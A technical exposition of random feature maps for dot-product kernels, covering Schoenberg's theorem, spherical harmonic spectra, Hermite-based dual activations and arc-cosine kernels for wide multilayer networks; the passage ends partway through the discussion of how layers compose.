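# Random Features for Dot-Product Kernels and What They Show about Multilayer Neural Networks

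## Kernels, random features and wide networks

Random features turn each input into a list of random numbers, so that the inner product of two lists approximates a kernel, a measure of how similar the two inputs are. Rahimi and Recht introduced the technique in 2007, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, to make kernel methods practical on large datasets. These methods make predictions from similarities to the training examples. The technique was later used in the theory of neural networks, because a network whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values computes such a list. If the weights are Gaussian and the inputs all have the same length, the kernel that a very wide network of this kind approximates is a dot-product kernel, meaning that it depends on two inputs only through their inner product.

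### Multilayer networks

A multilayer network turns an input x, a vector of d numbers, into an output by repeating one step. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation, to every entry of the result. Apart from the indexing, the definition of Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, reads:

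h₀ = x,  hₗ = σ(Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ) for l = 1, …, L,  f(x) = w·h_L + c

The vectors h₁ to h_L are the hidden layers. The depth is L, the number of hidden layers, and the width is the number of entries in the largest one. A popular activation is ReLU, max(z, 0). With a linear activation, the network would be a linear function plus a constant, however many layers it had.

Training starts from random weights, usually independent Gaussians whose variance shrinks as the number of inputs to the layer grows, so that the entries of hₗ keep a moderate size at any width. Gradient descent then repeatedly computes how the training error changes with each weight and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.

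The output is linear in the last-layer weights w and nonlinear in all the others. If the hidden matrices stay frozen, finding w is a least-squares problem with a closed-form solution. If training also changes the hidden matrices, the error is in general no longer a convex function of the weights, and the standard guarantees for gradient descent do not carry over directly. This is why theorists like to study frozen networks.

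### Kernels and the functions they produce

Kernel methods also combine a nonlinear treatment of the input with a linear fit. They start from a feature map φ, which sends x to a longer vector φ(x), and predict with w·φ(x). Take d = 2 and

φ(x) = (x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²).

The inner product of two such vectors is

φ(x)·φ(x′) = x₁²x′₁² + 2x₁x₂x′₁x′₂ + x₂²x′₂² = (x·x′)².

For x = (1, 2) and x′ = (3, 1), summing the products of the three features gives 9 + 12 + 4 = 25, and squaring the inner product gives 5² = 25. In two dimensions the saving is trivial, and the features can just as well be computed explicitly. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) notes that an explicit map of this sort involves no approximation. In 1,000 dimensions, the kernel (x·x′)⁴ corresponds to about 42 billion distinct monomials, but evaluating it takes only about a thousand multiplications. Any algorithm that needs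 only inner products can therefore work in the larger space without computing any vectors there, which is known as the kernel trick.

A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, x′) whose Gram matrix K, the table of values k(xᵢ, xⱼ), has no negative eigenvalue for any finite set of points. Equivalently, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative, whatever the numbers cᵢ. Every feature map φ yields a kernel, because this sum equals the squared length of Σ cᵢφ(xᵢ). Conversely, Mercer's theorem gives a feature map, possibly with infinitely many entries, for any continuous kernel on a closed and bounded set. Whether a function of the inner product alone is a kernel in every dimension depends only on the signs of its power-series coefficients.

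The functions w·φ(x) make up the kernel space (formally, a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS). The norm ‖f‖ of a function in it is the length of the shortest w that produces it. For the kernel (x·x′)² in two dimensions, x₁² has norm 1 and x₁x₂ has norm 1/√2. The coordinate x₁ is not in the space, so this kernel cannot fit it exactly on the whole plane, however much data is available. Adding a high power to the kernel with a small coefficient brings functions of that degree into the space, but with large norms. For example, adding 0.01(x·x′)⁴ brings in x₁⁴ with norm 10.

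### Kernel ridge regression and its cost

Given n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), kernel ridge regression picks the function f in the kernel space that minimises

Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²,

where the ridge λ > 0 sets how heavily the norm counts against the fit. The space may have infinitely many dimensions, but the search reduces to n numbers. Any w splits into a part built from the training vectors φ(xᵢ) and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part leaves every training prediction unchanged and only adds to the norm, so the best w has none. It follows that f(x) = Σ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), a result known as the representer theorem. Substituting this form turns the objective into ‖Kα − y‖² + λαᵀKα, and the minimiser is

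α = (K + λI)⁻¹y.

Some works, including the survey *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020), average the squared errors instead of adding them, so nλ appears in their formulas where λ appears here.

Applying the formula requires storing the n² entries of K and, if the system is solved directly, on the order of n³ operations. With 100,000 training points, the Gram matrix has ten billion entries, which take up 80 GB at eight bytes each, and solving the system takes roughly 10¹⁵ operations. Prediction is also slow, because the kernel has to be evaluated between each new input and every training point. Support vector machines, a kernel method for classification, need only some of the training points for prediction. But in *Random Feature Maps for Dot Product Kernels*, Kar and Karnick (2012) cite several results showing that the number needed grows without bound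 as the training set grows, which they call the "curse of support".

Now suppose that a map z sends each input to D numbers with z(x)·z(x′) ≈ k(x, x′). Stack the training lists into an n-by-D matrix Z and fit a linear model to them:

w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀy,  f(x) = w·z(x).

This takes about nD² operations and storage for nD numbers. For the same 100,000 points and D = 1,000, that is about 10¹¹ operations and 0.8 GB. After training, one can discard the data and keep only w and the recipe for z. The predictions are identical to those of exact kernel ridge regression with the kernel z(x)·z(x′), so the approximation error comes entirely from the difference between that kernel and the intended one.

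### Random features as a Monte Carlo average

To find such a map, write the kernel as an average over random draws of some parameter ω:

k(x, x′) = E[ψ(ω, x) ψ(ω, x′)].

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) uses the term "random features scheme" for a function ψ together with a distribution of ω that satisfies this equation. Monte Carlo estimation replaces the expectation with a mean over ω₁, …, ω_D, drawn independently of each other and of the data. If z(x) lists the D values ψ(ωⱼ, x), each divided by √D, then z(x)·z(x′) is the mean of D independent terms, each with the kernel value as its expectation. Its typical error shrinks like 1/√D, so halving the error takes four times as many features. The paper also bounds the number of features needed to approximate one particular function f from the kernel space. When ψ is bounded, on the order of ‖f‖²/ε² features are enough for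 an expected root-mean-square error of ε. The input dimension affects this bound only through the norm ‖f‖, which can be very large.

Rahimi and Recht worked with shift-invariant kernels, which depend only on the difference x − x′. By Bochner's theorem, a continuous function of x − x′ with value 1 at zero is a kernel exactly when it is the Fourier transform of a probability distribution. Rahimi and Recht draw frequencies ω from that distribution and use cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) as the features. For a single frequency, the inner product of the features of x and x′ is cos(ω·(x − x′)), and its average over ω is the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), the frequencies are standard Gaussian vectors. With D frequencies, the probability of an error of ε or more at a given pair of inputs is at most 2exp(−Dε²/2), so about 1,060 frequencies keep the error below 0.1 with 99% probability,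 whatever the input dimension d. To bound the error for all pairs in a bounded region, Rahimi and Recht need D of order d/ε², times a logarithmic factor.

None of this carries over directly to (x·x′)², because moving both inputs by the same vector leaves x − x′ unchanged but changes the inner product. Two copies of (1, 0) have kernel value 1, and after a shift by (1, 0) they have value 16. Kar and Karnick add that a shift-invariant kernel is always bounded, whereas a non-constant dot-product kernel grows without limit on an unbounded domain. If the inputs have unit length, then ‖x − x′‖² = 2 − 2t, where t is the inner product, so every function of t is also a function of the distance r = ‖x − x′‖, and t² becomes (1 − r²/2)². Bochner's theorem still yields no probability distribution of frequencies for this function, because the theorem concerns the whole space. There, two points at distance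 3 would have the value 12.25, but a shift-invariant kernel can never exceed its value at distance zero, which is 1 in this case. Such large values do not arise on the unit sphere, where points are never more than 2 apart. Liu and colleagues describe such functions as stationary but indefinite.

Fourier features do work for some dot-product kernels. On the unit sphere, for example, exp(t − 1) is the Gaussian kernel. This case matters in practice because, as *Improved Random Features for Dot Product Kernels* (2022) points out, the attention mechanism of the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, uses an exponential of inner products. Most dot-product kernels need a different function ψ.

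### A substitute for a kernel and a model of a network

Two groups of researchers use random features, for purposes that are easy to run together.

Some researchers use random features to approximate a kernel with less computation. They keep D well below n and treat the randomness as an error to reduce. Early results were encouraging but uneven. On a census dataset with 32,000 examples, Rahimi and Recht's ridge regression on 500 Fourier features took 9 seconds and misclassified 14.9% of the test points, while an exact support vector machine took 7 minutes and misclassified 15.1%. On a forest-cover dataset with 522,000 examples, 5,000 Fourier features cut the training time from 44 hours to 71 minutes, but the error rose from 2.2% to 11.6%. A different random map, which records the cell of a randomly shifted grid that each input falls into, had an error of 2.2% after 25 minutes of training.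 The exact machines also minimised a different loss, so not all of the difference is due to the features. The choice of map evidently matters as much as the number of features. Computing D Fourier features normally takes about Dd operations per input. Mahabadi, Silwal and Wagner (2026), in *Random Fourier Features in Near-Linear Time*, proved that a structured random matrix reduces this to about (d + D) log d for the Gaussian kernel, with almost the same error bound.

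Other researchers use random features as a solvable model of a neural network. They draw the hidden weights of a one-hidden-layer network at random, freeze them, and train only the last layer. The D hidden units are then D random features, with ψ(ω, x) = σ(ω·x), and as D grows, the network approaches kernel regression. Here D may be as large as n or much larger, and the effect of its finite size is part of what they want to understand. The activation and the distribution of the weights determine the kernel, which is not chosen in advance, and some kernels do not arise this way.

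Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) give a recent example in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. Most training labels follow a simple rule, the sign of a fixed linear function of the input, and the rest are random and have to be memorised. For random features and dot-product kernels, they computed the errors on the rule and on the memorised facts in the limit where the numbers of examples, dimensions and features grow in proportion. A larger ridge can reduce the error on the rule but increase the error on the facts. On a version of the task using CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, fixed kernels showed the same trade-off, while representations learned by deeper networks eased it considerably. The solvable model correctly predicted the behaviour of fixed kernels, but it cannot describe the improvement from learned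 representations.

Random features may approximate their kernel to many decimal places and still be a poor model of a neural network whose hidden weights change during training.

Three questions follow. The first is how to build random features for a dot-product kernel and how many are needed. The second is which properties of the kernel are preserved when random features replace it. Close agreement on individual kernel values does not settle this, since Liu and colleagues found that a better approximation of the kernel does not necessarily improve predictions. The third is what networks with frozen random weights, and the kernels they approach as their width grows, show about multilayer networks whose weights are all trained.

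## Which functions of an inner product are kernels

Inner products of real features always form a kernel, and a limit of kernels is also a kernel. Random features can therefore approximate a function κ(x·x′) to any accuracy only if that function is itself a kernel. Even a function as simple as 1 − t can fail to be one. For two opposite unit vectors, x and −x, its Gram matrix has 0 on the diagonal and 2 off it, which gives a negative eigenvalue, −2. In 1942 Isaac Schoenberg worked out which functions are kernels, both in a fixed dimension and in all dimensions at once.

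### Dot-product kernels and their neighbours

A dot-product kernel has the form k(x, x′) = κ(x·x′), where κ is a function of one real variable. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, separate this class from the larger one of rotation-invariant kernels, which may also use the lengths ‖x‖ and ‖x′‖. Rotating both inputs together changes neither the lengths nor the inner product. The Gaussian kernel is rotation-invariant, but on the whole space it is not a dot-product kernel, because

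‖x − x′‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x′‖² − 2x·x′

involves the lengths. It is also shift-invariant, but the two properties are independent. If the distance in the exponent is the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, the kernel is still shift-invariant, but its values change when the inputs rotate.

Normalised kernels have the form ‖x‖‖x′‖κ(t), where t is now the cosine of the angle between the inputs. Random layers of ReLU units without biases give kernels of this form because doubling the input of such a layer doubles every output. Bietti and Bach (2020) point out in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* that every function in the resulting kernel space is ‖x‖ times a function of the direction x/‖x‖.

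On the unit sphere, every rotation-invariant kernel is a function of the inner product t = ⟨x, x′⟩ alone, because all vectors have length 1. Since ‖x − x′‖² = 2 − 2t, a Gaussian kernel of width σ, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), becomes exp((t − 1)/σ²), with power-series coefficients a_k = exp(−1/σ²)/(σ²ᵏ k!). The Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖) becomes exp(−√(2 − 2t)).

### Schoenberg's theorem

Let κ be continuous on [−1, 1]. In the form given by Berg and Porcu (2015), in *From Schoenberg coefficients to Schoenberg functions*, the theorem is that κ(x·x′) is a kernel on the unit sphere in every dimension if and only if

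κ(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + …, with every a_k ≥ 0 and a finite sum of the a_k.

Kar and Karnick observe that the same condition applies if the inputs fill the whole unit ball. The functions eᵗ and (1 + t)³ satisfy it, but tanh t = t − t³/3 + … does not, so in some dimensions tanh is not a kernel.

The "if" half follows from four facts. The inner product is a kernel, with x itself as the feature map. A product of two kernels is a kernel: if φ_a(x) are features for one of them and ψ_b(x) for the other, then the products φ_a(x)ψ_b(x), one for each pair (a, b), are features for the product, since

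Σ φ_a(x)ψ_b(x)φ_a(x′)ψ_b(x′) = (Σ φ_a(x)φ_a(x′)) (Σ ψ_b(x)ψ_b(x′)).

Hence every power of x·x′ is a kernel, and so is the constant 1, with a single feature equal to 1. Adding kernels with non-negative weights keeps the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) non-negative, so the result is also a kernel. The same holds for convergent infinite series, because a limit of non-negative numbers is non-negative.

The "only if" half is harder, and its proof uses the fixed-dimensional version of the theorem. In one elementary step, Kar and Karnick note that any n points span a space of at most n dimensions, so a function that fails to be a kernel on some n points in an infinite-dimensional space already fails in dimension n.

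### The weaker condition in a fixed dimension

A dataset has one particular dimension, and on the unit sphere in d dimensions some power series with negative coefficients are kernels too. The right building blocks there are the Gegenbauer polynomials P_k. Normalised so that P_k(1) = 1, the first four are

P₀ = 1,  P₁ = t,  P₂ = (dt² − 1)/(d − 1),  P₃ = ((d + 2)t³ − 3t)/(d − 1).

Orthogonality distinguishes the polynomials P_k. If t is the inner product of two independent, uniformly random points on the sphere, then P_j(t)P_k(t) has mean zero whenever j ≠ k. The density of t is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2). In three dimensions the P_k are the Legendre polynomials, and in two dimensions P_k(cos θ) = cos kθ.

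Schoenberg proved that a continuous κ is a kernel on the sphere in d dimensions exactly when κ = Σ b_kP_k, with every b_k ≥ 0 and Σ b_k finite. For a fixed κ, the coefficients b_k depend on d.

P₂ is a good test case, because its constant term is negative. To see that it is a kernel in dimension d, map x to the d-by-d matrix xxᵀ − I/d. Multiplying two such matrices entry by entry and adding up gives

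t² − 2/d + 1/d = t² − 1/d,

which is P₂ times (d − 1)/d. In dimension d + 1, take d + 1 perpendicular unit vectors. The Gram matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −1/(d − 1) everywhere else, so each row adds up to 1 − d/(d − 1) = −1/(d − 1). That row sum is an eigenvalue, and it is negative. For d = 2, the matrix is 3-by-3 with entries 1 and −1, and the eigenvalue is −1. The same vectors exist in every higher dimension, so P₂ fails in all of them. Gneiting (2011), in *Strictly and non-strictly positive definite functions on spheres*, proved that every Gegenbauer polynomial of degree 2 or more fails one dimension up.

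Under the weaker condition, we can subtract a constant c of up to 1/d from t², because t² − c = (1/d − c)P₀ + ((d − 1)/d)P₂. This allowance shrinks to zero as d grows. The same happens at every degree, since P_k(t) approaches tᵏ. Berg and Porcu proved that for a function that is a kernel in every dimension, the b_k converge to the power-series coefficients a_k. The a_k are therefore limits of non-negative numbers and cannot be negative, which proves the missing half of the theorem.

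A function with a negative power-series coefficient can be a kernel on a sphere, but not on a ball around the origin, whatever the ball's radius or dimension. P₂, for example, fails if the origin is an input, because its diagonal entry there is −1/(d − 1). In general, suppose κ has a power series with coefficients a_k. For each k, there are points xᵢ and weights cᵢ for which the weighted sum of every monomial of degree below k vanishes, but that of some monomial of degree k does not. When the points are scaled by a factor ε, the sum of cᵢcⱼκ(ε²xᵢ·xⱼ) is a_kε²ᵏ times a positive number, plus terms of order ε²ᵏ⁺² and higher. A negative a_k would make this sum negative for small ε, which a kernel does not allow, so every a_k must be non-negative.

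Kar and Karnick exclude functions that satisfy only the Gegenbauer condition, because these functions stop being kernels beyond some dimension and because negative coefficients do not suit their construction of random features. The first reason matters little for data on a sphere of known dimension. The second applies to their particular construction, and other constructions use the Gegenbauer polynomials directly.

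Fitting arbitrary labels exactly without a ridge requires the Gram matrix of any set of distinct points to be invertible, not just to have non-negative eigenvalues. According to Gneiting's review, for d ≥ 3 the matrix is always invertible if and only if b_k > 0 for infinitely many even and infinitely many odd k. The exponential eᵗ meets this condition, but polynomials do not. Even functions also fail, because they give x and −x identical rows in the Gram matrix.

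### Spherical harmonics and their eigenvalues

A feature map exists for every kernel, but which functions the kernel method learns easily depends on the kernel's spectrum. A function f is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue μ if the average of κ(x·x′)f(x′) over a random input x′ equals μf(x). A component of size c along an eigenfunction of mean square 1 adds c²/μ to the squared norm in the kernel space. When the number of examples n is large enough that averages over the data are close to averages over the input distribution, kernel ridge regression with penalty λ multiplies this component by μ/(μ + λ/n). This leaves components with μ far above λ/n almost unchanged and shrinks those with μ far below it nearly to zero.

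If x′ is uniform on the sphere, all dot-product kernels have the same eigenfunctions, the spherical harmonics. A harmonic of degree k is a polynomial in which every term has degree k and whose second derivatives ∂²/∂xᵢ² add up to zero, restricted to the sphere. The harmonics of degree 1 are the linear functions. Those of degree 2 include x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂², but not x₁² + … + x_d², which is constant on the sphere and so belongs to degree 0. For k ≥ 2, the number of linearly independent harmonics of degree k is

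N(d, k) = C(d + k − 1, k) − C(d + k − 3, k − 2),

where C(a, b) is the binomial coefficient. There is one harmonic of degree 0, and there are d of degree 1. The first binomial counts the monomials of degree k, and the second removes the polynomials with a factor ‖x‖² = 1, which reduce to a lower degree. For fixed k and large d, the count grows like dᵏ/k!. In 100 dimensions there are 5,049 harmonics of degree 2, 171,600 of degree 3 and 4,416,225 of degree 4.

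All harmonics Y of one degree share an eigenvalue, which the Funk–Hecke formula gives as a one-dimensional integral:

E[κ(x·x′)Y(x′)] = μ_kY(x),  μ_k = (1/Z) ∫ κ(t)P_k(t)(1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) dt,

where the integral runs from −1 to 1 and Z is the integral of the weight (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) alone. In other words, μ_k is the mean of κ(t)P_k(t) for two random points. The shared eigenvalue reflects symmetry. Averaging against a dot-product kernel commutes with rotations, and rotations can turn any one harmonic of degree k into a set that spans all the others.

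The harmonics also explain why each P_k is a kernel. For harmonics Y_{k,j} that are orthonormal under the uniform distribution, the addition formula is

Σ_j Y_{k,j}(x)Y_{k,j}(x′) = N(d, k)P_k(x·x′),

so up to a constant factor, the harmonics of degree k are a feature map for P_k. Han, Zandieh and Avron (2022), in *Random Gegenbauer Features for Scalable Kernel Methods*, use a related identity that avoids computing any harmonics. If w is uniform on the sphere, P_k(x·x′) is N(d, k) times the mean of P_k(w·x)P_k(w·x′), which is already a random feature scheme.

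Combining the addition formula with the eigenvalues gives

κ(t) = Σ μ_kN(d, k)P_k(t).

Hence b_k = N(d, k)μ_k, and Schoenberg's condition in dimension d is that no eigenvalue is negative. Setting t = 1 shows that the eigenvalues, counted with their multiplicities, add up to κ(1). If κ(1) = 1, no μ_k can exceed 1/N(d, k). In 100 dimensions, the eigenvalue for degree 3 is therefore at most 1/171,600 for any such kernel.

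The eigenvalues can also be read off the power series, for which *A Spectral Analysis of Dot-product Kernels* (2020) provides an explicit formula. In the notation used here, Berg and Porcu's conversion to Gegenbauer coefficients amounts to

μ_k = Σ_{j≥0} a_{k+2j} · (k + 2j)! / (2^(k+2j) · j! · (d/2)(d/2 + 1)⋯(d/2 + k + j − 1)),

with the final product equal to 1 when k + j = 0. Each power of t contributes to its own degree and to every second degree below it. For κ(t) = t², the formula gives μ₀ = 1/d, μ₂ = 2/(d(d + 2)) and zero for all other degrees. For fixed k and large d, the first term dominates if a_k > 0, and μ_k ≈ k! a_k/dᵏ.

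### Smoothness and the decay of the eigenvalues

A complementary question is how fast μ_k shrinks as k grows with d fixed. Here what matters is the smoothness of κ at the two ends of the interval. A power series with a finite sum at t = 1 is infinitely differentiable everywhere in between. Bietti and Bach consider kernels that behave near the ends like

κ(1 − s) = polynomial + c₊s^ν + …,  κ(−1 + s) = polynomial + c₋s^ν + …,

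for small s ≥ 0, where ν > 0 is not an integer. Under a technical condition that allows them to differentiate these expansions, they proved that μ_k is asymptotically a constant, depending on d and ν, times

(c₊ + c₋)k^(−d−2ν+1) for even k and (c₊ − c₋)k^(−d−2ν+1) for odd k.

If the bracket is zero, the eigenvalues of that parity decay faster. The proof starts by integrating the Funk–Hecke integral by parts, as one does for the Fourier coefficients of a smooth function. Each round contributes a factor of 1/(k(k + d − 2)), until the fractional power at an endpoint prevents another. If κ is infinitely differentiable on the closed interval, μ_k decays faster than any power of k.

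The end t = 1 is where the two inputs coincide. Since s = ‖x − x′‖²/2 there, a term in √s is a kink in the distance. At t = −1 the inputs are opposite. Four examples show the effect of both ends:

| Kernel on the sphere | Fractional power at t = 1 | Fractional power at t = −1 | Decay of μ_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, exp(t − 1) | none | none | faster than any power |
| Laplace, exp(−√(2 − 2t)) | −√2 s^(1/2) | none | k^(−d) |
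| Random step units, 1 − arccos(t)/π | −(√2/π) s^(1/2) | (√2/π) s^(1/2) | k^(−d) for odd k; zero for even k ≥ 2 |
| Random ReLU units, (√(1 − t²) + t(π − arccos t))/π | (2√2/3π) s^(3/2) | (2√2/3π) s^(3/2) | k^(−d−2) for even k; zero for odd k ≥ 3 |

The last row contains zeros because ReLU is the sum of an even function, |z|/2, and a linear one, z/2. A layer of ReLU units without biases can therefore produce odd functions only if they are linear, so its kernel fails Gneiting's condition for invertible Gram matrices. Random biases restore the missing degrees, as do additional random ReLU layers, which leave the exponent unchanged.

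The exponent also identifies the kernel space. Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025) recall in *Beyond ReLU* that the kernel space is a Sobolev space of order r > (d − 1)/2 exactly when the eigenvalues decay like k^(−2r) for every degree k. Such a space consists, roughly, of functions whose derivatives up to order r have a finite mean square. Here r = (d − 1)/2 + ν, which is d/2 for the Laplace kernel and d/2 + 1 for ReLU layers with random biases. Holzmüller and Schölpple extended the result to activations that are smooth except at zero. If the layer has random biases and the m-th derivative of the activation, with m ≥ 1, is the first to jump at zero, then ν = m + 1/2. Smooth non-polynomial activations, such as tanh, give eigenvalues that decay faster than any power of k.

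These rates are informative mainly in low dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a million examples are too few to determine a general combination of the 4.4 million harmonics of degree 4, so the behaviour of μ_k for k in the hundreds hardly matters, and the first few power-series coefficients are more informative. Ranking the eigenvalues with repetitions leads to the same conclusion. There are on the order of k^(d−1) harmonics up to degree k, so eigenvalues that decay as k^(−d−2) in the degree decay only as i^(−(d+2)/(d−1)) in the rank i, which is little faster than 1/i for large d.

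### Data that are not uniform on the sphere

The data distribution does not affect whether κ is a kernel, or the kernel space and its norm, but it does change the spectrum. Suppose the inputs stay on the sphere, with a density between c and C times the uniform one, for positive constants c and C. The mean square of any function then changes by a factor between c and C, while its norm in the kernel space stays the same. The i-th largest eigenvalue therefore also changes by a factor between c and C. The eigenvalues decay at the same rate as before, but those of the same degree are generally no longer equal, and the eigenfunctions are generally no longer harmonics.

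When the lengths of the inputs vary, a single function of t no longer describes the kernel. Han and colleagues expand any dot-product kernel that has a power series into Gegenbauer polynomials of the cosine, multiplied by functions of the two lengths. In high dimensions, the lengths often vary little relative to their mean. For Gaussian data with variances γ₁, …, γ_d along the principal directions, Karkada and colleagues note that the variance of ‖x‖² divided by the square of its mean is 2/d_eff, where d_eff = (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ². With 1,000 equal variances, ‖x‖² typically deviates from its mean by about 4.5%.

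Unequal variances have a larger effect. For mean-zero Gaussian data, Karkada and colleagues approximate the eigenfunctions by products of Hermite polynomials, the orthogonal polynomials of the Gaussian distribution, one for each principal direction. If the polynomial in direction i has degree αᵢ, and these degrees add up to k, the approximate eigenvalue is

k! a_k · γ₁^α₁ γ₂^α₂ ⋯ γ_d^α_d.

They proved that this approximation becomes exact in the limit of a very wide Gaussian kernel, and for dot-product kernels whose coefficients k! a_k fall off quickly enough. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, proved upper and lower bounds of the same product form, up to constants that do not depend on d. If every variance is 1/d, the product formula gives k! a_k/dᵏ for all eigenfunctions of degree k, which agrees with the result on the sphere. If the variances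 are unequal, eigenfunctions of the same degree can have different eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues of different degrees can overlap. For example, the kernel eᵗ has k! a_k = 1, so if the strongest direction has variance 0.5 and a weak one has variance 0.001, the quadratic function of the strong direction has eigenvalue 0.25 and the linear function of the weak direction has eigenvalue 0.001. Karkada and colleagues found that the approximation also describes kernels on several sets of natural images well, so on such data a kernel method may learn some quadratic functions long before some linear ones.

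## How a wide multilayer network gives a dot-product kernel

Schoenberg's theorem requires the coefficients a_k to be non-negative and to have a finite sum, but otherwise allows any values. In a wide layer of random units, each a_k is the square of a number that depends only on the activation. Stacking such layers composes the resulting function with itself. Training all the weights, not just those of the last layer, leads to a second kernel, which under suitable assumptions is also a function of t.

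### One layer of random units

Take two inputs x and x′ of unit length and a hidden layer of D units without biases. The entries of the weight vectors ω₁, …, ω_D are independent standard Gaussians, and the layer's output is

h(x) = (σ(ω₁·x), …, σ(ω_D·x))/√D.

A unit's pre-activation, the number ω·x that enters its activation, is a sum of independent Gaussians with coefficients xᵢ, so it is Gaussian with variance ‖x‖² = 1. For the two inputs, the same weights give the pre-activations U = ω·x and V = ω·x′, whose covariance is E[UV] = Σ xᵢx′ᵢ = t. U and V are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, so their variances and covariance determine their joint distribution. Both variances are 1, so this distribution depends on the inputs only through t.

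The inner product h(x)·h(x′) is the mean of D independent copies of σ(U)σ(V). If σ(U) has a finite mean square, the law of large numbers takes this mean to

κ(t) = E[σ(U)σ(V)]

as D grows. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2017), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, call this function the dual activation of σ. Its value at t = 1 is E[σ(U)²], the limit of the squared length of h(x). At t = 0 it is (E[σ(U)])², because uncorrelated Gaussians are independent. An activation is normalised if κ(1) = 1, in which case a wide layer approximately preserves the length of its input. Normalised ReLU is √2 max(z, 0), where the factor √2 makes up for the half of the pre-activations that ReLU sets to zero.

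The argument relies on the weights being Gaussian. If they were instead +1 or −1 with equal probability and σ(z) = z², then E[σ(ω·x)²] would be 1 for x = (1, 0) but 2 for x = (1, 1)/√2, even though t = 1 in both cases. Rotating a Gaussian weight vector does not change its distribution, so the expectation cannot depend on the input's direction in this way.

### From Hermite coefficients to the power series

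The Hermite polynomials H_k are orthonormal under the standard Gaussian distribution. The first four are

H₀ = 1,  H₁ = z,  H₂ = (z² − 1)/√2,  H₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

Any activation with a finite mean square has an expansion σ = Σ b_kH_k with b_k = E[σ(U)H_k(U)]. (From here on, b_k is a Hermite coefficient, not a Gegenbauer coefficient.) The dual activation follows from the identity that E[H_j(U)H_k(V)] equals tᵏ if j = k and zero otherwise.

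To prove it, start from the generating function

exp(sz − s²/2) = Σ sᵏH_k(z)/√(k!).

Write this down once for U with the parameter s and once for V with the parameter r, multiply, and take the expectation. Since sU + rV is Gaussian with variance s² + r² + 2srt, the mean of exp(sU + rV) is exp((s² + r²)/2 + srt). The squares cancel, which leaves

Σ sʲrᵏE[H_j(U)H_k(V)]/√(j! k!) = exp(srt) = Σ (srt)ᵏ/k!.

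On the right, s and r always appear with the same power. Comparing coefficients gives the identity, and inserting the expansion of σ into E[σ(U)σ(V)] gives

κ(t) = Σ b_k²tᵏ.

So a_k = b_k². These coefficients are nonnegative and do not depend on d, so κ is a kernel on the sphere in every dimension. Conversely, if κ satisfies Schoenberg's condition for all dimensions, the activation with b_k = √a_k has κ as its dual. The sign of each b_k is arbitrary, so many activations share the same kernel. Functions that are kernels only up to some dimension, like the Gegenbauer polynomial P₂, have a negative coefficient and cannot arise from Gaussian units.

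Differentiation also carries over. Since H_k′ = √k H_{k−1}, the dual of σ′ is Σ k b_k²tᵏ⁻¹, which is κ′(t).

The dual of the step function can be computed geometrically. The pre-activations depend only on the projection of ω onto the plane of x and x′, and the direction of this projection is uniform. Both pre-activations are positive when this direction is within 90° of both inputs. These directions form an arc of length π − θ out of 2π, where θ = arccos t is the angle between the inputs. The normalised step function equals √2 on positive numbers, so its dual is 2(π − θ)/2π = 1 − θ/π. This step function is the derivative of normalised ReLU, so the dual of ReLU is the integral of the step's dual over t, with the constant chosen to make it 1 at t = 1.

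| Normalised activation | Dual activation κ(t) | Power series |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, z | t | t |
| Step, √2 if z > 0 and 0 otherwise | 1 − arccos(t)/π | 1/2 + t/π + t³/(6π) + 3t⁵/(40π) + … |
| ReLU, √2 max(z, 0) | (√(1 − t²) + t(π − arccos t))/π | 1/π + t/2 + t²/(2π) + t⁴/(24π) + … |
| Exponential, exp(z − 1) | exp(t − 1) | (1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + …)/e |

The last row is the Gaussian kernel on the sphere. In 2009, Cho and Saul derived the kernels for step units, ReLU units and higher one-sided powers of z in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, and named them arc-cosine kernels. The first two are now commonly written κ₀ and κ₁. The ReLU kernel κ₁ is close to a quadratic polynomial. Daniely and colleagues calculated that its terms up to degree 2 make up about 97.7% of its value at t = 1, and those up to degree 4 about 99.1%.

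### Composing layers

Now feed h(x) into a second random layer with its own independent Gaussian weights. Once the first layer is drawn, the pre-activations of each unit in the second are exactly Gaussian. Their variances are ‖h(x)‖² and ‖h(x′)‖², and their covariance is h(x)·h(x′). If the first layer is wide and σ is normalised, these numbers are close to 1, 1 and κ(t). The second layer therefore applies κ to κ(t) instead of to t. After l layers, the inner product approaches

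Σ_l(t) = κ(Σ_{l−1}(t)),  Σ₀(t) = t.

For perpendicular inputs and normalised ReLU, the first layer gives κ₁(0) = 1/π ≈ 0.318. For the second, arccos(0.318) ≈ 1.247, so

κ₁(0.318) ≈ (0.948 + 0.318 × 1.895)/π ≈ 0.494,

and the third gives κ₁(0.494) ≈ 0.605. The angle between the two representations shrinks from 90° to 71.4°, 60.4° and 52.8°.

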